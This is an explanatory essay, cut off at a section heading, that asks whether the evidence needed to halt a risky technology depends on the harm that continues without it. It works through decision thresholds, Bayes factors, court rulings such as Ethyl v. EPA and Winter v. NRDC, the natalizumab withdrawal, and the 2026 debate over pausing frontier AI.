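# Does the evidence needed to halt a risky technology depend on the harm that continues without it?

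## What the question asks

Governments, regulators and companies sometimes stop the development or use of a technology because they fear it will do serious harm. They withdraw drugs, ground aircraft and forbid pesticides. A halt is any such stop, whether temporary (a pause or suspension) or with no set end (a ban). The people who order a halt rarely know exactly how dangerous the technology is, so they need a rule for how much evidence is enough. Many of these technologies also relieve harm, and people disagree about whether the rule should take account of the harm that will continue without them.

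Suppose a disease would kill 1,000 people a year without treatment, and a new drug saves 400 of them. Doctors then report a few deaths from a rare infection and suspect that the drug kills about 40 patients a year. The regulator must decide whether to suspend it. An adviser who says the harm under the status quo is too great to ignore could be arguing for suspension, because of the deaths the drug may cause, or against it, because of the deaths the disease would cause without the drug.

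If "the status quo" means the world without the drug, the adviser is thinking of the people whom the disease kills and the drug could save. This is status-quo harm, which people suffer now and the technology might relieve. If the phrase means the present course, on which doctors keep prescribing the drug, the adviser is thinking of the 40. This is the harm of continuing, which is to be expected from the technology if nobody intervenes. The regulator should need stronger evidence to suspend the drug if more people would die without it, but weaker evidence if the drug might kill more people.

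The expected harm of continuing is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The evidence is meant to establish that probability, so only the size of the harm should lower the standard of evidence. A regulator who also lowers the standard because the danger seems likely counts the probability twice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a choice of this kind over natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug. The drug reduced relapses and slowed disability rather than saving lives, but its side effect could kill. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*, the agency approved the drug in November 2004. Three patients in clinical trials then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a serious viral infection of the brain. In February 2005 the manufacturer withdrew the drug and the FDA put the trials on hold. The drug returned in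 June 2006, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed. According to reporters' accounts in California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*, Russell Katz, who directed the FDA's neurology division, said at the time that he expected more cases and "additional deaths", but weighed them against a significant benefit.

### What happens if nobody intervenes

To work out what a halt would achieve, a regulator first has to forecast what would happen without one. That forecast is the baseline for measuring both the good and the bad effects of the halt.

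Doing nothing also has outcomes, and they can be as uncertain as those of acting. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate will save the lake, some that it will recover by itself, and some that it will die either way. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's effects on animals that drink there count as −5, treating the lake scores −5, −5 or −17, depending on which scientists are right, and doing nothing scores −12, 0 or −12. The legal scholar Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, describes a similar case, in which people might release microbes to clean up nuclear waste or an oil spill. The microbes could escape and cause harm, but the waste is also a hazard until it is treated.

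The effect of regulatory inaction depends on whether a technology is already in use. If a regulator does nothing while a product awaits approval, patients go without it and their disease continues, whereas inaction after the product is in use leaves patients taking it. Natalizumab went from being in use to awaiting approval within months. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006), marketing stopped on 28 February 2005, and the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, applied to sell the drug again on 26 September. Inaction by the FDA meant more infusions in January 2005, but by October it kept the drug off the market.

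A halt also does not restore the world as it was before the product existed. Some patients who stop taking natalizumab suffer a rebound of their multiple sclerosis, and *Catastrophic outcome of patients with a rebound after Natalizumab treatment discontinuation* is about cases where the rebound was disastrous. People who never took the drug do not run that risk, so it is a possible harm of halting a product in use but not of refusing to approve one.

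When a technology is still under development, doing nothing lets its makers go on improving it, so today's harms are a poor guide to next year's. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is in this position in the United States, where no public authority has the legal power to halt it before harm occurs, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A forecast of the harm without a government halt also has to include what the companies would do voluntarily. Anthropic has put off its next training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* If a government now ordered a pause, the delays these companies had already chosen would not count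 among its effects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), entirely rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train and test their systems. If he is right, any single figure for the risk of continuing includes a guess about what developers will do.

### Total harm and relievable harm

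In the invented case, the drug saves 400 people and may kill 40. Whether those figures rule out a suspension, however strong the evidence, depends on what patients would receive instead. Suppose an older drug would save 390 of the same 400. A one-year suspension would then lose ten lives, and it would prevent 40 deaths if the doctors' suspicion is right. It would make no difference to the other 390, or to the 600 whom neither drug can save. The case for suspension would therefore depend on how strong the evidence for the doctors' suspicion is.

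The loss from halting a technology is everything the halt takes away, including the relief it delays or prevents. This loss is nearly always smaller than the total of present suffering. It depends on how much of that suffering the technology could relieve, how much of that relief would come from something else anyway, and how long the halt would last. A six-month suspension of the invented drug, for example, results in five additional deaths. If the technology has not yet relieved any suffering, the loss also depends on the chance that it ever will.

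The restrictions of 2006 fit this way of counting. The FDA steered natalizumab towards patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them, which kept it available to the people a halt harmed most. A halt can also have effects that last after it ends. The timeline in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* shows that the number of patients taking the drug was still well below expectations years after its return. It is unclear how much of that shortfall the withdrawal caused, since the risk of PML was itself a good reason for some patients to avoid the drug.

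For AI, the total harm that continues could be much larger than the part that a halt would stop the technology from relieving. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei wrote of its enormous promise. It proposes that developers spend at least 75 per cent of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public instead of on building better AI. A halt to developing stronger systems would give up far less of the relief AI could bring if existing systems can do much of the medical work than if cures need stronger ones. Anyone who cites the world's deaths from disease as a reason against a halt should therefore give some evidence about whether cures need stronger systems.

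### Probability, new evidence and the burden of proof

People who ask for "more evidence" may be talking about a probability, the strength of new data, or who is responsible for producing the data.

The halting threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a halt is the better choice. In the invented case, it is the probability of a lethal side effect above which suspension is better. That threshold is 25 per cent, because a suspension would certainly lead to ten deaths and would prevent 40 only if the suspicion is right.

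How much new evidence the regulator needs in order to reach the threshold depends on where the regulator starts. The usual measure is the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. It multiplies the prior odds:

odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before it

The threshold for halting, a probability of 25 per cent, is odds of 1 to 3. A regulator who first thought the danger 1 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 99) needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 33 to reach it. One who began at 5 per cent (1 to 19) needs a factor of about 6. One who began at 30 per cent needs no new evidence to halt, and would need evidence of safety to carry on. The three could therefore disagree about "the standard of evidence" even though they agree on the threshold.

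The same arithmetic shows that a clean record may be only weak evidence of safety. When natalizumab was approved, about 1,100 patients had taken it for a year or more, and no case of PML had appeared in the trials, according to the FDA (2005). If the drug had caused PML in one patient in 1,000 over that time, a group of that size would still have had no cases about a third of the time. The absence of cases therefore reduced the odds of such a danger only to about a third of what they had been.

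A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, while a burden of proof determines who must produce it and who loses if it is missing. The scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at the Wingspread conference in 1998 wanted the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to carry the burden. Critics took this to mean that proponents must prove safety with certainty, which would stop almost everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception, because a burden can come with any standard. It adds that whether someone has "reversed" the burden depends on the status quo, and that it is clearer to ask who has to prove what.

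In January 2005, anyone who wanted natalizumab off the market needed evidence against it. A year later, after the drug had been withdrawn, Biogen Idec needed evidence for it. Psychiatric Times reported that FDA staff called the risk of PML "not well quantified" and so were unsure for which patients the balance of risk and benefit was acceptable. Ignorance of the risk had helped keep the drug on sale, but after the withdrawal it became a reason not to bring the drug back. Slides hosted by the National Academies list the rate of infection as a major uncertainty and the benefit at two years as well established. Despite the uncertainty, patients who knew that the drug could kill them asked for it back, and the FDA's advisers unanimously agreed, subject to major restrictions.

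The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but a reason to avoid studying it if it may sell until someone else proves harm. The standard of proof can vary with the remedy. Stone presumes that a ban should require more certainty of harm than a warning label.

### False alarms and missed hazards

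Any threshold will sometimes give the wrong result. It may halt a technology that was safe enough (a false alarm, or type I error) or fail to halt one that was not (a missed hazard, or type II error). With the same data, a rule that produces fewer of one error will usually produce more of the other. Scientists guard mainly against false positives because a false finding distorts later work. Several authors cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy want regulators to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer hazards. This advice suits a chemical with a cheap substitute much better than a drug with none, because halting the drug by mistake also does serious harm.

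A treatment can be "safe enough" and still cause harm. Natalizumab raises the risk of PML. About 4 in every 1,000 treated patients develop it, and roughly 70 to 75 per cent of those survive, according to the systematic review *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*. The 2005 withdrawal followed three cases in about 3,000 patients, according to The Medical Letter. That is a quarter of the rate in the review, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the risk grows with longer treatment. So the suspicion was correct, and the danger was if anything larger than it first looked. The withdrawal was probably right for patients with a good alternative, but it may still have been a false alarm for those with none.

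Writers on AI disagree sharply about which error is worse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, holds that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, holds that never developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. Much of their disagreement is about the factual question of how long a halt would last. Grace thinks a stopped AI industry probably wouldn't stay stopped for very long, while wolajacy expects investors to pull out and a pause to turn into a long "AI winter". Grace's ranking is much easier to defend if a false alarm would delay the technology by a few years than if it would prevent it altogether.

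### Why the question is pressing for frontier AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability but warned that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. He wrote that his own father had died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. On 30 November he still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The objection to all such proposals is that people will die because of the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom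 (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, counting only the interests of people who exist now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want development stopped, maintain that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Bostrom answers, in a passage that the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes, that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Both sides warn of death under the status quo, which for Yudkowsky and Soares is the present course and for Bostrom is the world without the technology.

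## How the cost of halting sets the probability that justifies a halt

The halting threshold comes from comparing what a halt saves with what it costs. Let p be the probability that a technology causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and let L be the number of people the catastrophe would kill. The expected harm of continuing is then p × L. A halt rarely removes all of that risk, so let r be the fraction it does remove. On average, the halt saves p × r × L lives. If C is the cost of halting, also in lives, the halt is the better choice when

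p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold:

p > C / (rL)

For the invented drug, C was 10 and rL was 40, which gives the threshold of 25 per cent. The threshold is proportional to the cost of halting, and inversely proportional to the size of the catastrophe and to the share of the risk that a halt removes. Status-quo harm therefore affects how much evidence a halt needs only through C, the part of that harm the halt would prolong.

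Under the formula, losing 1,000 lives for certain is as bad as a one in 1,000 chance of losing a million. Not everyone accepts this, and some would give extra weight to a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

It also assumes that society pays the cost of halting whether or not the danger is real. That suits the invented drug, which goes on saving patients even if it kills others. It does not suit a technology whose catastrophe would wipe out the benefit too. If an AI system would kill the very patients it was supposed to cure, halting it takes no cure away from them. The halt then has a cost only if the technology is safe, which has a probability of 1 − p, and it is the better choice when p × r × L > (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives a slightly different threshold:

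p > C / (C + rL)

The two thresholds are close when the cost of halting is small relative to the lives at stake, and they diverge as it grows. If C equals rL, the first threshold is 100 per cent and the second is 50 per cent. If C is greater than rL, the first threshold exceeds 100 per cent, and no evidence of danger could justify the halt, because the technology would save more people than the halt would even if the catastrophe were certain.

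### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a two-year halt to a technology that would save 100,000 lives a year. The halt would lead to 200,000 deaths that the technology would have prevented. The technology might also cause a catastrophe that kills 50 million people, and the halt would halve the probability of that, so rL is half of 50 million, or 25 million. The threshold probability is 200,000 divided by 25 million, or 0.8 per cent. If the technology would save one million lives a year instead, the halt would lead to two million deaths and the threshold would be 8 per cent.

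The strength of evidence needed rises a little faster than the threshold. If a regulator starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999, reaching a threshold of 0.8 per cent, or odds of 1 to 124, requires a Bayes factor of about 8. Reaching a threshold of 8 per cent, or odds of 2 to 23, requires a factor of about 87. Three independent warning signs, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, would together give a factor of 8. A factor of at least 87 would require seven such signs.

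If the catastrophe were ten times larger, killing 500 million people, the threshold would return to 0.8 per cent, although two million people would still die because of the halt. The table gives these cases and two others.

| Lives the technology saves each year | Deaths in the catastrophe | Share of risk the halt removes | Halting threshold | Bayes factor needed from 0.1% | Bayes factor needed from 1% |
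|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 million | 1/2 | 0.8% | 8 | none |
| 1 million | 50 million | 1/2 | 8% | 87 | 9 |
| 1 million | 500 million | 1/2 | 0.8% | 8 | none |
| 10 million | 50 million | 1/2 | 80% | about 4,000 | about 400 |
| 100,000 | 50 million | 1/20 | 8% | 87 | 9 |

How strong the evidence for a halt must be depends on how many lives the technology would save compared with how many people the catastrophe would kill. An argument against a halt is incomplete if it cites only the lives saved, even if that is a million a year, and so is an argument for a halt that cites only the catastrophe.

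If the threshold for halting is 0.8 per cent, a regulator who already thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous needs no new evidence to halt it. The decision depends on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, regardless of whether that probability comes from a new experiment or from what the regulator already had reason to believe. A regulator who starts at 2 per cent would need evidence at least two and a half times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous to justify continuing.

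A prior also needs grounds, such as the accident record of similar technologies or a known mechanism by which the harm could happen, so a hunch is not enough to justify a halt.

### How much of the risk a halt removes

In the last row of the table, the technology saves only 100,000 lives a year, yet the threshold is 8 per cent because the halt removes only a twentieth of the risk. This could happen if, for example, developers in other countries carry on, or developers at home resume after two years with the same methods. In the second case, the halt delays the catastrophe by two years but does not prevent it. A halt that removes none of the risk gives up the technology's benefits without making anyone safer, however likely the catastrophe is.

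Lukas Gloor made this point about AI in a June 2024 post, *AI pause can be the best course of action*. He was answering critics who think a pause is so extreme that only very high confidence in disaster could justify it. Gloor put the risk of "AI ruin" at 70 per cent, but he thought arguing over that figure was distracting people from whether a pause would reduce the risk. He argued that even if the risk were only 5 per cent, a five-year pause that cut it to 4 per cent would clearly be good, despite the preventable deaths in those five years.

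In the formula, p is 5 per cent and r is one fifth, so the pause lowers the risk by one percentage point. If ruin means the death of all 8 billion people now alive, that prevents 80 million expected deaths. Gloor did not estimate how many deaths AI could prevent, but a five-year pause would lead to more deaths than it averts only if AI would otherwise have prevented over 16 million a year, starting at once. That is a great many, so his conclusion is fairly safe if the pause removes a fifth of the risk. If it lowered the risk only from 5 to 4.9 per cent, 1.6 million preventable deaths a year would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

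Gloor assumed that a pause would reduce the risk, and asked for "a robust argument" that it would. He also accepted that a pause could have bad side effects, such as making it hard to restart development or letting a country with different values get closer to building the technology first. He thought people should judge the best pause they could realistically get, rather than one that made no attempt to limit these effects. This is fair, but it means that a campaigner for a pause needs evidence about both the danger and how much a pause would reduce it. The higher p is, the smaller that reduction can be. At Gloor's own figure of 70 per cent, a halt that led to two million deaths to reduce the risk of 50 million would need to remove only about 6 per cent of the risk. At 8 per cent, it would need to remove half.

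One commenter argued for waiting until there is a significant chance of imminent danger. If huge campaigns tried and failed to stop the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet finished, and then the next two models, and nothing terrible happened, people would ridicule the idea of pausing, and nobody would listen when a dangerous system did arrive. Gloor agreed that timing matters. In the formula, this objection is an extra cost of an early attempt, since a false alarm now makes a later halt less likely. GPT-5 has since come out without a catastrophe, and many employees of frontier AI companies still called for pacing in 2026. That is mild evidence against the commenter's fear, though a real test would require a large campaign that had staked its reputation on stopping one release.

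### Similar reasoning in the courts

American judges have used parts of this reasoning, at first without algebra. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency found "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the order, arguing that the agency had to prove actual harm. Ethyl, one of the challengers, added that the harm must at least be "probable".

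The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that no fixed probability marks the point where danger begins, because danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". Both a small risk of great harm and a great risk of smaller harm can endanger the public. He relied on a case about a mining company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Another appeals court had allowed the authorities to act in that case, although only an unproved medical theory linked swallowing the waste to cancer. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The threshold C/(rL) is likewise inversely proportional to L when C and r are fixed.

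Wright also considered the cost of acting. Section 108 of the Act at the time required an actual "adverse effect" on health before the EPA could list a pollutant. He found this stricter test reasonable because a listing caused so much disruption. Within a year the agency had to issue national air standards, and the states had to meet them on a fixed timetable, with health taking precedence over cost and existing technology. Another provision concerned what a halt would achieve. Before banning an additive outright, the agency had to find that its likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. All three parts of the formula therefore had a rough counterpart in the statute, although Wright was interpreting what Congress had written and did not try to count lives.

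He allowed the agency to rely on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses". Certainty about lead would have come too late, for reasons that also apply to other technologies. The harm might appear only after a lifetime of exposure. Almost everyone breathed the lead, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison, and people also took in lead from food and paint. Scientists could not ethically get answers sooner by giving people large doses.

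In the main dissent, Judge Wilkey assumed for the sake of argument that the agency had read the law correctly, but still found the evidence too weak. He cited an EPA scientist's conclusion that lead in the air accounted for only 3 per cent of the difference in blood lead between city and suburban residents. He argued that removing lead from petrol would do significant good only if petrol contributed significantly to the lead in people's blood. In the formula's terms, he disputed p and r but not the threshold.

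Ten years later Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote the comparison as a formula. The case was about a preliminary injunction, an order that controls what someone may do until a trial decides who is right. A maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to honour the contract for the time being. Posner reasoned that a judge who must act on an incomplete record should choose the course that minimises the cost of being mistaken. Let P be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge should grant it only if

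P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

This is the same as P > Hd / (Hd + Hp), where the threshold has the same form as C/(C + rL). A plaintiff with a 40 per cent chance of winning should get the injunction if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it. Judges can also count harm to third parties on either side.

Posner's P is the chance that the plaintiff is legally in the right, not the chance that a technology is dangerous. But his reasoning also applies to halting a technology, as does his restriction to irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair after the trial. If a halt turns out to have been unnecessary, the government could in principle compensate a company for two years of lost sales, but not a patient who died waiting.

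Posner said that he was not offering a new legal standard, and that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors. Nobody had done so in this case. The court judged the distributor's loss to be substantial partly because the distributor held unsold stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. A law article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987), called his efforts to "Benthamize" procedure, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "an abomination in theory and practice". False precision is a danger, but a judge who refuses to use numbers still has to decide which mistake would be worse, and so makes the same comparison less openly.

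The Supreme Court has since set a stricter test. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because it might injure whales and dolphins. The lower courts held that the groups had a strong legal case and so needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, called that standard "too lenient". A plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, that the plaintiff will probably win, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, preferring a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case makes up for a lower likelihood of harm.

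Under the threshold C/(rL), a large enough harm can make up for a low probability, but a fixed requirement that harm be likely prevents this. If a court took "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent, a plaintiff who proved a 10 per cent chance of 50 million deaths would lose, even if the injunction cost next to nothing. Such a minimum has some merit in court, because anyone with a remote fear may ask a judge to stop somebody else's work, and legislatures can choose a lower standard for particular dangers, as Congress did for fuel additives. But it would miss far too many hazards as a general rule for catastrophic technologies.

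Roberts came closer to the formula when he turned to costs. He held that even if the exercises were likely to injure marine mammals, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the injury. The appeals court had dismissed the Navy's worries as "speculative" because the Navy had never trained under the proposed restrictions. Roberts answered that this is almost always so when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. A forecast of the cost of halting deserves to be taken as seriously as a forecast of the harm of continuing, since neither the cost nor the harm has happened yet.

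The two sides disputed the evidence of harm. The Navy pointed to 40 years of sonar training in those waters without a documented injury to a marine mammal, but its own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries. The groups replied that the most vulnerable species, beaked whales, dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so people would not necessarily notice the injuries. If they were right, a clean record was almost as likely with the harm as without it, so the record's Bayes factor was close to 1. The Navy had also stopped contesting four of the six restrictions. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with Roberts in part, could not tell what the other two would achieve because nobody had estimated how much harm would remain with those four in place.

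### Who should set the threshold

For Wright and Posner, how sure an official must be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists should apply the same rule before they declare something true.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgements as scientists. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out the argument in steps. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough. That decision presupposes a value judgement, because it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Carl Hempel called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

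Rudner compared a drug with a batch of belt buckles, in a passage that Wavell later quoted in *Zygon*. People would demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that the drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but much less before accepting that the buckles are sound. The more harm a drug could do, the stronger the evidence of its safety has to be. The same reasoning implies that weaker evidence of danger is enough for a warning. Statistical thresholds for drug trials reflect a judgement of this kind in a single figure.

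In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas uses the same argument against the view that values may influence which ideas scientists think of but should not influence how they test them. In a later passage, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, she urges scientists to weigh the "social and ethical consequences of error" and "set burdens of proof accordingly". By burdens she means how strong the evidence must be, not who has to produce it.

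Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it, and should let the people who have to act set the threshold. This has clear advantages for decisions about halts, because one finding often informs several decisions, and halting would do more harm in some cases than in others. A scientist who announced only that natalizumab was "unsafe" would have made the same decision for patients with a good alternative and for patients with none.

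A yes-or-no report is also least useful when the threshold for halting is low. Suppose an expert panel calls a danger "established" only if it is more likely than not. The panel would answer "not established" whether the probability was 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, although a regulator with a threshold of 0.8 per cent should continue in the first case and halt in the second. If the panel lowered its own standard because the catastrophe would be so large, the regulator might lower the threshold again for the same reason, counting the size of the catastrophe twice.

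Jeffrey's proposal does not fully remove value judgements, because scientists have to make choices before they arrive at a probability. In the EPA's evidence on lead, for example, a study of seven cities had found no close match between lead in the air and lead in people's blood. The agency re-analysed the data to take better account of other sources of lead, and found that lead in the air did make a significant difference, though it was not the most influential factor. Before stating the probability that leaded petrol harms children, a scientist must decide which analysis to trust and how cautious to be.

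Whether this defeats Jeffrey's argument depends on how much scientists still have to choose. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel separates the claim that scientists should keep their values out of science from the claim that they can, at least in principle, avoid significant value judgements of this sort. If the second claim is false, scientists cannot do what the first requires. But even scientists who cannot fully avoid such judgements can report a range of probabilities and say which choices lead to the high and low ends. Regulators could use that more easily than a verdict. The dispute also doesn't affect the formula, since Rudner and Jeffrey can both agree that the cost of error should set the threshold for action. They disagree about whether scientists should do any of that weighing.

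### When the probability is disputed or unknown

The threshold C/(rL) does not depend on p, so people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on the threshold, and then see whether their disagreement affects the decision. In the 2024 exchange, Gloor said that the people whose judgement he respects most put the probability of AI ruin anywhere from roughly 15 to 90 per cent. That whole range lies above both 0.8 and 8 per cent, so with either threshold everyone in it should choose the halt. A range of 0.1 to 5 per cent is much narrower, but people within it would disagree about what to do if the threshold were 0.8 per cent.

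But Gloor's range leaves out the sceptics, and agreement on a halt is easy to find among people who already take the danger seriously. Another commenter told him that many sceptics would not accept even 5 per cent, and he answered that this was a separate discussion.

If experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, whether they justify a halt can depend on how the regulator combines them. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 per cent, and one expert says 0.1 per cent while another says 5 per cent. Their simple average is 2.55 per cent, well above the threshold. Another common method, taking the geometric mean of the odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 19), gives about 1 to 138, or 0.72 per cent, just below it. The highest estimates have the most influence on a simple average. For example, nine experts at 0.01 per cent and one at 10 per cent average about 1 per cent. The geometric mean is more sensitive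 to very low estimates, so a single expert who says "one in a trillion" can pull it close to zero. A regulator should choose the method before seeing the estimates.

The effect of the halt may be as uncertain as the danger. Suppose the two-year halt in the first row of the table is equally likely to halve the risk or to raise it by 30 per cent, perhaps because less careful developers would take the lead. The halt then removes a tenth of the risk on average, and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 4 per cent.

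The formula is least helpful when the catastrophe is enormous and the probability tiny. If the technology in the same example could kill all 8 billion people, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000. Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 20,000 chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 1 in 200,000 chance, but the decision would depend on the difference. Counting future generations among the victims lowers the threshold so far that almost any halt would be justified. But anyone who counts them in L must also count what they would lose if the halt became permanent, which makes both sides of the comparison vast and uncertain.

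Wright's exclusion of hunches and wild guesses is a sensible protection. A regulator can insist on some data, or a mechanism that experts have examined, before giving a claimed danger any weight, but should then insist on the same for claimed benefits, so that a speculative cure counts for no more than a speculative catastrophe. (Some precautionary principles go further and compare the worst outcomes without using probabilities.) Within those limits, we can still use the formula to work out what each side has to believe. If a halt would lead to two million deaths and would halve the risk of 50 million deaths, its opponents must think the probability of catastrophe is below 8 per cent, and others can ask them why. When neither side has a good answer, a short halt may be justified even below the threshold, if people would use the time to find out who is right.

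## Waiting for more evidence while harm continues

A regulator can decide today by comparing the probability of catastrophe with the halting threshold. Often, though, more evidence is coming, and the regulator could wait for it before making a final decision. People keep dying in the meantime, either from the harm the technology could relieve or from the technology itself, so the regulator also has to decide when to stop testing.

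### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald looked for a quicker way to inspect munitions. Inspectors usually tested a fixed number of items before they accepted or rejected a batch. Under the method Wald published in 1945, the inspector updates the Bayes factor for the batch being bad after testing each item. The inspector rejects the batch if the Bayes factor rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the factor falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average.

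How far apart the limits should be depends on the losses from each test and from a mistake. Suppose doctors are testing a new drug on everyone who has a certain disease. Half the patients take it and half do not, and at the start the drug is as likely to do harm as good. Each month of the trial causes some deaths, because half the patients are getting the worse treatment. A wrong verdict would cause 1,000 deaths. The doctors get one result a month, which is worrying two times in three if the drug is harmful and one time in three if it is beneficial. Each worrying result therefore doubles the odds of harm, and each reassuring one halves them. The table shows how long the doctors should continue the trial to minimize deaths.

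| Lives each month of the trial costs | Bayes factor needed for a verdict, for or against the drug | Average length of the trial | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 24 months | 0.4% |
| 10 | 16 | 11 months | 6% |
| 40 | 4 | 4 months | 20% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 month | 33% |
| 200 | none | no trial | 50% |

If each month of delay leads to 100 deaths, the doctors should act on a single result, even though it will mislead them a third of the time. If each month leads to 200 deaths, they would do better to toss a coin than to run the trial. Greater harm from waiting justifies deciding on less evidence, whichever option that evidence favors.

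A deadlier disease does not necessarily justify a shorter trial. If it doubles both the lives lost each month and the harm from a wrong conclusion, the doctors should demand as much evidence as before.

### What happens to patients during the tests

More often, regulators must either withhold a product from everyone while tests continue, which lets the existing harm go on, or leave it in use, which exposes people to the danger.

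In the earlier case of the invented drug, suspending it for a year leads to ten deaths, but prevents 40 if the doctors' suspicion is right. Suppose the suspicion is 10 per cent likely to be right, and finding out will take a year. If the regulator suspends the drug for that year and it turns out to be safe, ten people will have died unnecessarily. If it turns out to be dangerous, suspension was the right choice and there is no net loss of life. The expected loss from suspending it is therefore nine lives. If the regulator leaves the drug on sale, there is no loss if it is safe, but a net loss of 30 lives if it is dangerous, since it kills 40 people and saves ten. The expected loss from leaving it on sale is therefore three lives.

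At a 50 per cent probability of danger, five lives would be lost during testing if the drug were suspended and 15 if it stayed on sale. The two losses are equal at 25 per cent, which is the halting threshold. So if the tests work equally well either way, the regulator should leave the drug on sale during testing when the probability of danger is below the threshold, and suspend it when the probability is above.

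Unlike the harm from the trial in the table, which ended whatever the verdict, these harms can continue after the regulator decides. Patients who are dying without a withheld drug will go on dying if the regulator rejects it for good. Their deaths are a reason to approve the drug on less evidence, but not to reject it on less. Likewise, if the drug stays on sale, the deaths it may be causing are a reason to suspend it sooner, but not to declare it safe sooner. High status-quo harm is therefore a good argument for speeding up the tests and for ending a suspension once the results look reassuring, but a much weaker one for ending it with a ban when the results look bad. If the probability that the drug is dangerous rises to 90 per cent, another year of suspension would lose only one life in expectation, so the regulator can keep studying the drug instead of banning it.

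### Keeping options open

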